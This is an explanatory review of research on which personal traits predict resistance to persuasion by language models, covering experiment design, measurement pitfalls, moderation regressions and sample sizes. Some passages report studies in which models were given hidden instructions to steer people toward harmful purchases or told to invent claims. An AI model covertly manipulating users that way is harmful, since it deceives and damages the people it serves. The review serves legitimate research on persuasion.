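# Which Individual Traits Predict Resistance to Persuasion by Language Models

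## How language models persuade, and why people might differ

Language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can argue for almost any position they are told to take. In experiments, people who talk with a language model move, on average, toward the side it argued for, but the size of the shift ranges from large to almost none. Resistance means shifting less than other people do in response to the same persuasion attempt. Psychologists have looked for traits that predict it since the 1950s.

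A trait that changes the size of the persuasion effect is called a moderator. Candidates include prior certainty (how sure a person is of a belief before the conversation) and identity strength (how far a person's sense of self rests on a group or cause tied to the belief). Two others are need for cognition, the disposition to seek and enjoy effortful thinking, and actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and revise it when the evidence warrants. Trust in AI, a general readiness to rely on what AI systems say, is a more recent candidate.

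Someone who resists every argument will reject a true correction as readily as a lie. Researchers therefore need to measure discernment as well as resistance. Discernment is how far people move toward true claims minus how far they move toward false ones. A trait could increase resistance without changing discernment.

### The standard experiment

Most of the recent evidence comes from variations on one design. Participants read a statement of opinion, usually about a policy, and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group has a text conversation with a model told to argue for a particular stance. The control group has no persuasive conversation, or chats with a model about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again.

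The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp) of the scale. If treated participants finish at 58 on average and controls at 47, the effect is 11 pp. A control group is needed because second ratings also change for reasons unrelated to argument. People reread the question, misremember their earlier answer or guess at what the researcher wants. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so these changes should affect both equally and cancel out. Giving the control group a neutral chat instead of no chat also cancels any effect of spending ten minutes with a chatbot. Researchers can use the opening ratings to compare people who began from similar positions, which removes much of the noise.

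Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so most people heard a fair amount of argument.

### The size of the average effect

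In those 2025 experiments, the persuasion effect in the average condition was 9.4 pp. Some conditions used weak models or ineffective prompts, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personal information, which was 15.9 pp. Among people who initially disagreed with the stance, the corresponding effects were 15.2 and 26.1 pp, though they also had more room to move on the scale.

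Conversing with a model persuaded participants more than reading a message from it. A 200-word persuasive message moved them 6.1 percentage points when it came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.9 points when it came from OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A conversation moved people about 3 points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5.

More recent models are more persuasive, and they now outperform skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems and human persuaders on the same task, covering ten UK policy stances, with a neutral chat as the control. AI moved opinion by 13.9 percentage points (pp) across the first two experiments. It beat 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 pp. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.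 AI also beat by 5.9 pp a group of 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had a median of around 10,000 career conversations. Both margins come from an analysis that pools three experiments, in which AI's effect was nearer 13 pp. Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 pp relative to the control.

The average effect immediately after a text conversation with a capable model is somewhere between 9 and 14 percentage points. The higher figure is probably due partly to better models and partly to prompting, because every model in the 2026 attitude experiments received the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

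This is a change from the recent past. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between models and humans (a standardised difference of 0.02, where 0.2 counts as small). Its search for studies ended in May 2025, seven of its twelve estimates came from single messages rather than conversations, and several involved GPT-3, which is now very old. Format still seems to matter. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), raters scored Oxford-style debates between a language model and human experts, and the model won only 51.2% of the time. Those raters were judging a contest between two sides rather than talking one-to-one with an advocate who answered their own objections.

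These effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested their 2026 participants five to ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 pp had shrunk to 1.9 pp. The participants had also signed up for paid online surveys. Nobody knows how many other people would spend fifteen minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot, and those who would not may well differ in the traits at issue. The outcomes are mostly self-reported opinions, although AI also outdid canvassers at raising small donations of real money.

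### Why dense information seems to do the work

The evidence suggests that language models persuade by fitting many facts and apparent facts into a conversation, rather than by flattering people or tailoring appeals to the individual.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied which persuasion strategy the model was told to use. The strategies included storytelling, moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about the listener's experience and listening without judgement). An instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction. Strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 pp for each additional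 claim, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

That result is a correlation across conditions, and conditions with more claims might have differed in other ways. The 2026 study came closer to a direct test. An unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues forced some of the AI systems to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, the persuasion effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, and the AI lost its lead over debaters who had by then received extra coaching. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each dropped by nearly 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood dropped by a little over half as much.

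The restriction changed length, delay and claims together, so it cannot isolate the effect of claims. Two other results suggest that claims matter more than length. When the researchers put both in one statistical model, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, and the same relationship held among the human persuaders. The extra claims may bring diminishing returns: 25 claims for 4.2 pp is about 0.17 pp each, much less than the 2025 figure, though the two designs differ too much for a close comparison.

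Prompting the most persuasive models of 2025 to give more information made their claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78% under other prompts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself does not seem to persuade. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers helped run both studies, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models pressed for more information may run out of reliable facts.

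The typical participant in the 2026 study seems to have been poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or invented things, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These averages don't show whether some kinds of people are better at telling the difference.

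### What the averages leave open

An average effect of 12 percentage points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that a quarter of people moved 48 points and the rest didn't move. In the 2026 study, 48% of participants who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking with AI, while slightly more than half did not.

Giving the model information about the participant, such as age, party and prior opinion, increased persuasion by only 0.43 pp on average in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people respond to messages in broadly similar ways. The result is reasonable evidence that people differ little in *which* message works best for them, since tailoring can only exploit those differences. It is weaker evidence that people are similarly resistant. If a trait halved the effect of every possible message, people high in the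 trait would move half as far as people low in it, but the same message would be best for both, so personalisation would not help.

In the 2026 study, AI was more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. This does little to show which groups resist AI persuasion, because a group could be very resistant to both AI and humans and still be persuaded slightly more by AI.

Two older theories give reasons to expect differences between people, and they make different predictions about which way a given trait should push.

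### Weighing arguments or following cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s, using "elaboration" to mean thinking about the content of a message. On the central route to persuasion, a person weighs the arguments and changes opinion to the extent that they hold up. On the peripheral route, a person relies on cues in place of the arguments, such as whether the speaker is an expert, is likeable or seems to have a lot to say. Which route dominates depends on motivation and ability. Hölbling and colleagues note that personal relevance, prior knowledge and the complexity of the situation all affect motivation and ability. Chaiken (1980) made much the same distinction between systematic processing, in which a person works through the message in detail, and heuristic processing, in which a person applies simple rules to decide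 whether to accept its conclusion.

The theory predicts that careful thinkers will resist weak arguments and accept strong ones, not that they will resist persuasion in general. Petty and Cacioppo showed this in 1984 with students who read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a compulsory final exam. Students whom the proposal would not affect agreed with it more after reading nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who expected to take the exam agreed more after nine strong arguments than after three, but less after nine weak arguments than after three.

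Either route could explain the finding about dense information. Each claim in a long list might add a little real weight. A longer list also has a better chance of containing the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the length of the list as a cue that the case must be strong. Hackenburg and colleagues list all three possibilities and say they cannot tell them apart with their data. If the cue explanation is right, a long list of weak claims should persuade people who enjoy thinking hard less than it persuades others. If people are weighing the claims, those who enjoy thinking hard might be persuaded just as much as others or more, at least when the claims look good.

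Indirect evidence on whether people rely on cues when an AI persuades them is mixed. An AI's long, instant replies leave participants little time to think of counterarguments, which would favour reliance on cues. However, opinion change from shallow thinking usually fades faster, and the effect of AI did not fade faster than that of human persuaders. After five to ten months, 14% of the original AI effect remained, compared with 5% of the human effect. The remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so this is not a very precise test.

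Weighing claims carefully protects people only if they can tell a good claim from a bad one. A fabricated statistic that sounds plausible may pass as a strong argument, and a careful reader who can't check it could be persuaded more than an inattentive one.

### Taking in the message and yielding to it

William McGuire, another American social psychologist, proposed in 1968 that a message must clear two hurdles. The recipient has to take it in, which means attending to it and understanding it. The recipient then has to yield, meaning accept what it says. The chance that an opinion changes is the product of the two:

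chance of change = chance of taking in the message × chance of yielding to it

A trait can raise a person's chance of taking in a message while lowering their chance of accepting it. Intelligence is the usual example, because a more intelligent person is more likely to follow a complicated argument but also more likely to find something wrong with it. Self-esteem may work similarly, if people with low self-esteem are too distracted or withdrawn to absorb a message and those with high self-esteem are confident enough to reject one. In such cases, the chance of persuasion, which is the product of the two chances, is often highest at moderate levels of the trait.

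In a 1992 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, a hump-shaped pattern that McGuire's model allows. They also found that less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people. The model can explain this if most of the messages were simple enough for nearly everyone to follow, so that intelligence mainly affected yielding. But because the model has two unobserved probabilities to adjust, that of taking in the message and that of yielding to it, it can fit a rise, a fall or a hump after the fact. It becomes testable only when researchers measure intake separately or manipulate it.

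The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a trait that helps people absorb a message but also makes them harder to convince. The fourth column gives the result for an ordinary message, such as a leaflet or a speech. The last column gives the result for a chatbot that explains, rephrases and answers questions until 90% of people in every group have absorbed the message.

| Level of the trait | Chance of taking in an ordinary message | Chance of yielding | Chance of change, ordinary message | Chance of change, intake at 0.9 for all |
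|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With the leaflet, the middle group is the most likely to change its mind. The low group is gullible but misses most of what the leaflet says, so it is slightly less likely to change than the high group. A researcher who compared only these two groups would find a gap of 0.03 and might well conclude that the trait was irrelevant. With the chatbot, the low group follows the argument and its chance of change triples, so each step up in the trait now makes change less likely.

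The chatbot column is a hypothesis. It assumes that conversation raises intake to the same level for everyone and doesn't change yielding, and both assumptions are open to doubt. Participants in the 2026 study said they learned more from the unrestricted AI than from the version that wrote short, slow messages, which supports higher intake. But this learning was self-reported, and the feeling of having learned was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a rapid stream of claims may leave people "drowning in information", which could reduce intake for those who have the most trouble keeping up. A chatbot that answers objections presumably also overcomes some of them, which would increase yielding. If this happened mostly among people high in the trait, who have the most objections, the protective slope in the last column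 would flatten.

The hypothesis makes a testable prediction. In the table, replacing the leaflet with the chatbot adds 0.48 to the chance of opinion change in the low group, 0.18 in the middle group and nothing in the high group. If people who change all move about the same distance, the average shift in opinion should follow the same pattern. The roughly 3 extra percentage points that conversation added over a static message in the 2025 experiments should then come mainly from people low in traits that help people take in a message.

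A more basic objection is that taking in a message may not matter as much as McGuire supposed. Greenwald argued in *Cognitive Learning and Cognitive Response* (1968) that how well people retain a message's arguments is a poor predictor of how far it persuades them. On this view, persuasion depends on what they think in response. One person might remember every point a chatbot made along with a private rebuttal to each, while another forgets all the points but keeps the conclusion. Recall is an imperfect measure of intake, so the objection does not refute McGuire's model, but a researcher who tests the model with a memory quiz may learn little about why someone changed their mind.

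McGuire's formula also doesn't account for whether claims are true, although it is easy to extend. Suppose that two people each take in 90% of what a chatbot tells them, and that half of its claims are false. One yields to 30% of the claims they take in, whether true or false. The other yields to 50% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Both have an average 0.27 chance of being persuaded by a claim, so a study that measured only overall persuasion would rate them as equally resistant. But their discernment, the difference between their chances of being persuaded by a true claim and by a false one, is zero for the first person and 0.36 for the second (0.45 minus 0.09).

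## How to measure resistance and test a trait

Researchers test whether a trait makes people resistant by comparing how much a model persuades people with more of the trait and people with less of it. The result depends on what they count as persuasion, whether the model's claims are true, when they measure the trait and how many people take part. A mistake on any of these can make an irrelevant trait look protective, or hide a protective one.

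### Choosing the outcome

Most researchers measure resistance as in the standard experiment, by asking participants to rate their opinions. Ratings pick up small changes, and sharing a measure makes results fairly easy to compare across studies. The main weakness is that moving a slider takes no effort and doesn't commit participants to anything.

Some researchers also count how many people switch answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded both measures in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question the model always argued against the student, and 79% of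 students switched.

That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the student had little confidence on the last question. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of switching by luck as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives 40% for a confidence of 0.2 and 5% for a confidence of 0.9. The average across students was 40%.

Whether people switch answers is a risky outcome for trait research because it depends on their initial confidence as well as on how far they move. Suppose two students each move 30 points toward the model's answer. The one who began 20 points on their own side of the midpoint switches, but the one who began 90 points on their own side doesn't. Any trait that goes with high confidence will therefore appear to protect people, even if it has no effect on how far an argument moves them. A switch also carries less information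 than a rating. In the same experiment, a model that had been right on every earlier question moved confidence significantly further than one that had been right on half of them, but the difference in switching was not significant.

A simpler method is to ask people afterwards how far something changed their mind, but this works badly. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often report their attitude rather than the change in it. A committed supporter of a policy may answer that an argument made them more supportive when it made no difference. Graham and Coppock propose asking people what they would have thought without the information. The paper's *Errata* correct some details but uphold its main evidence that the usual question gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than the alternative does. People with a strong identity tend to hold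 strong opinions, so if they report the opinion instead of the change, identity strength will seem to predict persuasion. The Talk2AI study, discussed under need for cognition, has a self-reported outcome.

Someone protecting people from a scam or a political campaign will care most about people's actions, which their opinions may predict poorly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of farmed pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

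The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions. The first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. But other results support the same conclusion. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

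These correlations are across conditions rather than people, so they can't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were also the ones who signed. In an exploratory analysis of individuals in the same paper, opinions moved mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A researcher would therefore have classed the existing supporters as resistant if they looked only at opinions, but as the most susceptible if they looked only at signatures. A study about who will sign, pay or vote should measure that behavior and treat rated opinion as a second outcome.

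### Testing true and false claims separately

Suppose researchers could observe exactly how many points a model moves each of three people on a 0 to 100 scale. The numbers here are invented.

| Person | Movement toward true claims | Movement toward false claims | Average movement | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Measured by average movement, Ben is the most resistant and Ana the least. But Ben is rigid, ignoring true claims as readily as false ones, and only Cleo tells the two apart. An experiment using only false claims would miss this difference, because Ben and Cleo would move similar amounts, 2 and 4 points. An experiment using only true claims would rank Cleo as the most persuadable of the three, and a reader might wrongly conclude that she needs protection.

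The discernment score isn't enough by itself either. Someone who moved 20 points toward true claims and 10 toward false ones would score 10, higher than Cleo, despite believing the false claims considerably more. It is best to report both movements.

Many trait findings come from designs that can't distinguish Ben from Cleo. One example is *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which varied the country the model appeared to come from. Participants high in collective narcissism (roughly, an inflated belief in the greatness of one's own group) changed their attitudes less, regardless of whether the model seemed domestic or foreign. This is evidence of general resistance, but it doesn't show whether these participants would have moved further for true claims than for false ones.

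Comparing true and false claims is difficult because a model may argue less well for the false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from four experiments in which the model disagreed with the participant and had no track record that revealed whether it was right. The model persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Across all their conversations, however, models conceded in 8% of those in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only 1 of 1,467 in which they had to defend a right one. When Jones and colleagues removed the conversations with a concession, the advantage for correct answers shrank and narrowly lost statistical significance.

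Some of the participants' apparent discernment may therefore have been the model's failure to defend the false claim. But a model may also concede because the participant argued well, and removing that conversation discards a clear case of someone resisting a falsehood. The problem is smaller when a model can defend the false claims coherently. Nearly half of all the models' concessions came on a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day.

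### Measuring the trait before the conversation

Participants should answer the trait questionnaire before the conversation, because the conversation may change their answers. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points, for example toward a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. People who reported more trust in AI followed the chatbot's suggestions more often (a correlation of 0.22), but they answered the trust questions after the tasks.

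Trusting people may be easier to steer, or people may have reported more trust because they had just taken a chatbot's advice and had no reason yet to regret it. Four of the five groups had also received some form of warning about manipulation, which could have reduced both trust and compliance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise this problem and do not treat the scores as pre-existing traits.

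Trust in AI can change after a single short lesson. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured trust on a seven-point scale before and after a lesson. Average trust fell from 4.91 to 4.54 among people who watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and from 5.13 to 4.70 among people who did an interactive tutorial on how language models learn.

More stable dispositions should shift less, but they can still shift. Jones and colleagues measured susceptibility to persuasion with a questionnaire in an exit survey. By then, some participants had learned that the chatbot had talked them out of a right answer, so they may have described themselves as more gullible than they would have beforehand.

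Asking first can also bias the results, because people who have just answered a dozen questions about whether they trust AI may treat the chatbot more warily than usual. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the trade-off between this bias and the bias from asking afterwards. One design they consider randomly assigns people to answer the questionnaire before or after the treatment. They also derive limits on how far each kind of bias could have distorted the estimate. A simpler remedy, if the budget allows, is to measure the trait in a separate survey a week or two earlier.

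### Estimating moderation with a regression

Testing a trait requires a control group, just as testing the average effect does, because people low and high in the trait may change their answers by different amounts even when nobody tries to persuade them. Suppose that, after talking with a persuasive model, people low in some trait move 12 points toward its side and people high in the trait move 8. In the control group, where nobody argues for anything, people low in the trait drift 4 points in the same direction because they gave their first answer little thought, while people high in the trait don't drift. The persuasion effect is then 8 points for both groups, so the trait makes no difference to it.

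The usual way to make this comparison is a regression:

final rating = b0 + b1·treatment + b2·trait + b3·(treatment × trait) + b4·initial rating + error

Treatment is 1 for people who talked with the persuasive model and 0 for controls. The trait score is in standard deviations (SD) from the average, so an average person scores 0 and someone one typical step above average scores 1. Higher ratings mean more agreement with the model's side. The terms then have these meanings:

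- b0 is the baseline from which the other terms add or subtract.
- b1 is the persuasion effect for someone with an average trait score.
- b2 is the relation between the trait and the final rating among controls, given where they started.
- b3 is the change in the persuasion effect for each additional SD of the trait.
- b4 adjusts for people's opening positions.

The coefficient b3 measures how the trait relates to resistance. If b1 is 10 and b3 is −2, the persuasion effect is 12 points for someone 1 SD below average on the trait and 8 points for someone 1 SD above. The coefficient b2 does not measure resistance, but readers can easily mistake it for a result about resistance when a study reports only that a trait "predicts" people's final answers.

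To test whether a trait improves discernment, researchers can estimate b3 separately for true and false claims. A trait with a b3 of −2 for both makes people more like Ben, while a trait with a b3 of −2 for false claims and 0 for true ones makes them more like Cleo.

A reliable b3 doesn't show that the trait causes resistance, because researchers can randomly assign the conversation but not the trait. If people who enjoy effortful thinking also tend to have more education, education might explain their resistance. Researchers can test this by adding education and a treatment × education term to the regression, but they can only test alternative explanations they have measured. Whether the trait is the cause may not matter much for deciding whom to protect, since a trait can identify vulnerable people without causing their vulnerability, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to protect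 people by changing the trait.

### How many people a trait test needs

Trait tests need far more participants than most studies have. Suppose that half of the N participants are controls and that ratings have a residual SD (the spread left after the regression accounts for initial ratings) of 20 points. The standard error of the persuasion effect is then 2 × 20/√N, or 40/√N. A study has an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error.

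For an average persuasion effect of 10 points:

N = (2.8 × 40 / 10)² ≈ 126

With the trait in SD units, b3 has the same standard error, 40/√N, but it is likely to be much smaller than b1. For a moderation of 2 points per SD:

N = (2.8 × 40 / 2)² = 3,136

The moderation effect is a fifth the size of the main effect, so detecting it takes a sample about 25 times as large, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

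Questionnaires also measure traits imperfectly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.7, the slope per SD of the measured score shrinks from 2 points to 2 × √0.7, or about 1.67, and the required sample rises from 3,136 to 3,136/0.7 = 4,480.

The same formula, turned around, gives the smallest moderation that a study can reliably detect. These figures assume a perfectly reliable scale.

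| Participants | Smallest moderation detectable with 80% power, in points per SD |
|---|---|
| 150 | 9.1 |
| 233 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 3,136 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 |

If the average effect is 10 points and a trait reduces it by 9 points per SD, people 1 SD above average on the trait would move 1 point and people 1 SD below would move 19. Few psychological traits have effects that large, so a null result from 150 people is nearly uninformative.

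The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a related rule for traits with two equal groups, such as men and women. The gap between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If the gap is half as large as the overall effect, researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people. Two equal groups are 2 SDs apart, so an effect of 2 points per SD is a gap of 4 points. The standard error of that gap is 80/√N, so the required sample is 3,136 people, the same as in the calculation above.

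Tests of discernment need even larger samples, because they compare one b3 with another. If half of the participants hear true claims and half hear false ones, detecting a difference of 2 points per SD between the two b3 values takes about 12,544 people. If everyone hears both kinds of claim, and a person's random errors on the two kinds are unrelated, it takes about 6,272. If those errors are positively correlated, it takes fewer.

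Small studies report moderators quite often, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives two explanations. One is that researchers who find nothing split the sample by one characteristic after another until something turns up. The other is that researchers often mistakenly conclude that a trait matters because the effect is statistically significant in one group and not in the other. If the persuasion effect is 10 points among people low in a trait and 6 points among people high in it, each with a standard error of 4, only the first effect is significant. But the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of about 5.7, which is well within the range of chance.

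### A study with too few people and too many traits

The experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of an average effect but a poor test of traits. Its 233 participants each discussed three hypothetical decisions with an agent built on GPT-4o. About half discussed purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest discussed emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Some agents gave neutral advice, while others had hidden instructions to steer people toward a harmful option. In the purchase decisions, people shifted to a harmful choice 61% of the time with the basic manipulative agent and 28% with the neutral one.

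That difference is large and convincing. Sabour and colleagues also had participants fill in 14 trait scales beforehand, as they should, and found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in the financial decisions (p = 0.03). They suggest that less confident people defer to AI. But their regression has no treatment × trait term. It estimates how self-esteem relates to decisions across all the agents, including the neutral ones, so people with low self-esteem might have chosen worse whichever agent advised them. The agents also received each participant's personality scores, so some associations could reflect how an agent tailored its approach.

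The sample was too small in any case, with about 116 people facing each kind of decision. The outcome wasn't a 0 to 100 rating, but as a rough guide, the standard experiment with 116 people could reliably detect a moderation of about 10 points per SD, which is as large as a typical average effect. Having each person make three decisions helps less than it might seem, because their self-esteem is the same for all three. Several associations came close to significance, including the one between trust in AI and harmful financial decisions (p = 0.09). In a study this small, such results are weak evidence that a trait matters, and missing significance doesn't count as evidence that it doesn't.

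Sabour and colleagues tested 14 scales on two kinds of decision, and two of the 28 tests had p-values below 0.05. If no trait made any difference, we would expect about 1.4 such results by chance. The probability of getting at least two would be 41% if the tests were independent.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction is a standard safeguard against false positives from multiple tests. Researchers rank the p-values, compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, compare the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. With 28 tests, the first threshold would be 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The smallest p-value in the study was 0.008, for normative commitment (a tendency to feel bound to return favours), so no trait would be statistically significant after correction.

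*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) tested whether openness to experience, need for closure (a dislike of uncertainty) and political orientation changed how people responded to AI conversations about helping immigrants. After correction for multiple comparisons across all the interaction terms, few remained significant. Jones and colleagues corrected for the ten subscales of their susceptibility questionnaire, and one remained significant, but only when the outcome was change in confidence. When the outcome was switched answers, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

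Correcting for multiple tests makes each test stricter, so the study needs more people. It is usually better to choose one or two traits, the outcome and the analysis, and to register the plan publicly, before collecting data.

### Leaving room to move on the scale

A person who already rates a statement at 95 out of 100 can move only 5 points further toward agreement, however weak their resistance. Researchers call this remaining distance headroom. In a third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants' confidence moved 53 points toward the model's answer if they had initially disagreed with it, and 8 points away from it if they had initially agreed. The participants came from the same pool and the models had the same instructions, and headroom accounted for much of the difference.

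People who start near the end of a scale have little room to move further toward it, which distorts trait tests whenever the trait is linked to a particular starting position. Strong party supporters, for example, tend to start near the end of the scale on their party's policies. If the model argues for those policies, they will barely move, and identity strength will look like resistance. If the model argues against those policies, they will have more room to move than anyone else, which can hide real resistance.

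Researchers can deal with this in a few ways. They can have the model argue against whatever position the participant holds, as it did on the last question in Jones and colleagues' experiments, which leaves everyone at least half of the scale to move along. They can also compare people high and low in the trait who started from the same rating, or add a treatment × initial rating term to the regression so that b3 no longer reflects differences in headroom. The initial rating term alone doesn't do this, because it adjusts for where people end up and not for how far the model can move them.

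Headroom does not explain every result. In the petition experiments, existing supporters changed their opinions less than other people did, as a lack of headroom would predict. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that ceiling effects did not explain the contrast between opinions and signatures.

### Using language models in place of participants

Recruiting several thousand people is expensive, so a researcher might use language models as participants instead. The researcher can tell one copy of a model to be open-minded and another to be stubborn, then have a third try to persuade them both.

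Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, did something close to this, but to study AI agents rather than people. They gave agents a list of beliefs, each with a strength from 1 to 5, and told them how open-minded to be. The agents then read an argument against one of their beliefs about a case in professional ethics. Agents told to be more open-minded changed their view more often.

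The result shows that the instruction worked, not that open-minded people are easier to persuade. Bilgin and colleagues started from an equation in which open-mindedness multiplies the force of an argument, and wrote prompts that asked the models to predict its outcome, so the relationship was built into the simulation. The amount of change also depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini barely changed its answers at the lower settings, while Meta's Llama 3.3 changed them readily.

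The agents told to be open-minded became more willing to abandon both the better-supported view and the worse one, which made them more like Ana in the invented example. Only an experiment with human participants can show whether actively open-minded thinking makes people more like Cleo instead. Simulated participants can help researchers find mistakes in a script or an analysis plan before real participants arrive, but they can't be used to estimate b3 for people.

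## Testing prior certainty and knowledge

People who are sure of an answer are less likely to give it up after talking with a language model. It is harder to tell whether certainty itself protects them, and whether it protects true beliefs more than false ones. Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence, because their questions had right answers. In their experiments, confidence helped people keep right answers considerably more than it helped them keep wrong ones.

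### Certainty, extremity, knowledge and accuracy

Psychologists use "attitude certainty" for a person's sense that their opinion is correct. Rucker and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, treat it as a judgement about an opinion rather than part of the opinion. Two people might both rate a policy at 90 out of 100, one with no doubts and the other suspecting that an hour's reading could change the rating. Their opinions are equally extreme, or far from the neutral midpoint, but the first person is more certain.

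Researchers measure knowledge either by asking people how much they know about a topic or by giving them a quiz, and the two methods can give different results. They can measure certainty only by asking people how sure they are. Questions about policy opinions have no correct answer, so experiments on them can't show whether certainty helps people keep right answers or wrong ones.

Certainty was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Average confidence was 65% on a slider from 0 to 100%, but students in the first two experiments got only 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing. Even when participants reported at least 90% confidence, they were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, so confident people are probably right more often than this in ordinary life. One question asks which way a helium balloon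 moves inside a car that accelerates forward. (It moves forward.)

### Why certainty might cause resistance

Rucker and colleagues suggest several reasons why people who are certain of their views might resist persuasion. They may want more evidence before changing their minds, look harder for faults in opposing arguments, or pay less attention because they feel no need for more information. The last reason probably matters less with a chatbot than with a leaflet, since people have to read a chatbot's replies to answer them.

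None of these reasons depends on whether the belief is true. If they were the whole explanation, people who are certain would hold false beliefs as firmly as true ones, like Ben in the earlier example, who barely changed his mind about any claim.

Resisting persuasion can also make people more certain. Rucker and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty had people argue against a message. Everyone saw the same message, but some heard beforehand that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Neither group moved toward the message's position. Those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original opinion than those who thought the arguments were weak. In later experiments, people who resisted but felt they had done it badly became less certain.

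A researcher who measured only opinions would have missed both changes, which could matter when people talk to a chatbot repeatedly. Someone who resists a long stream of claims but can't think of a reply to most of them might keep the same opinion, hold it with less confidence, and be easier to persuade the next time.

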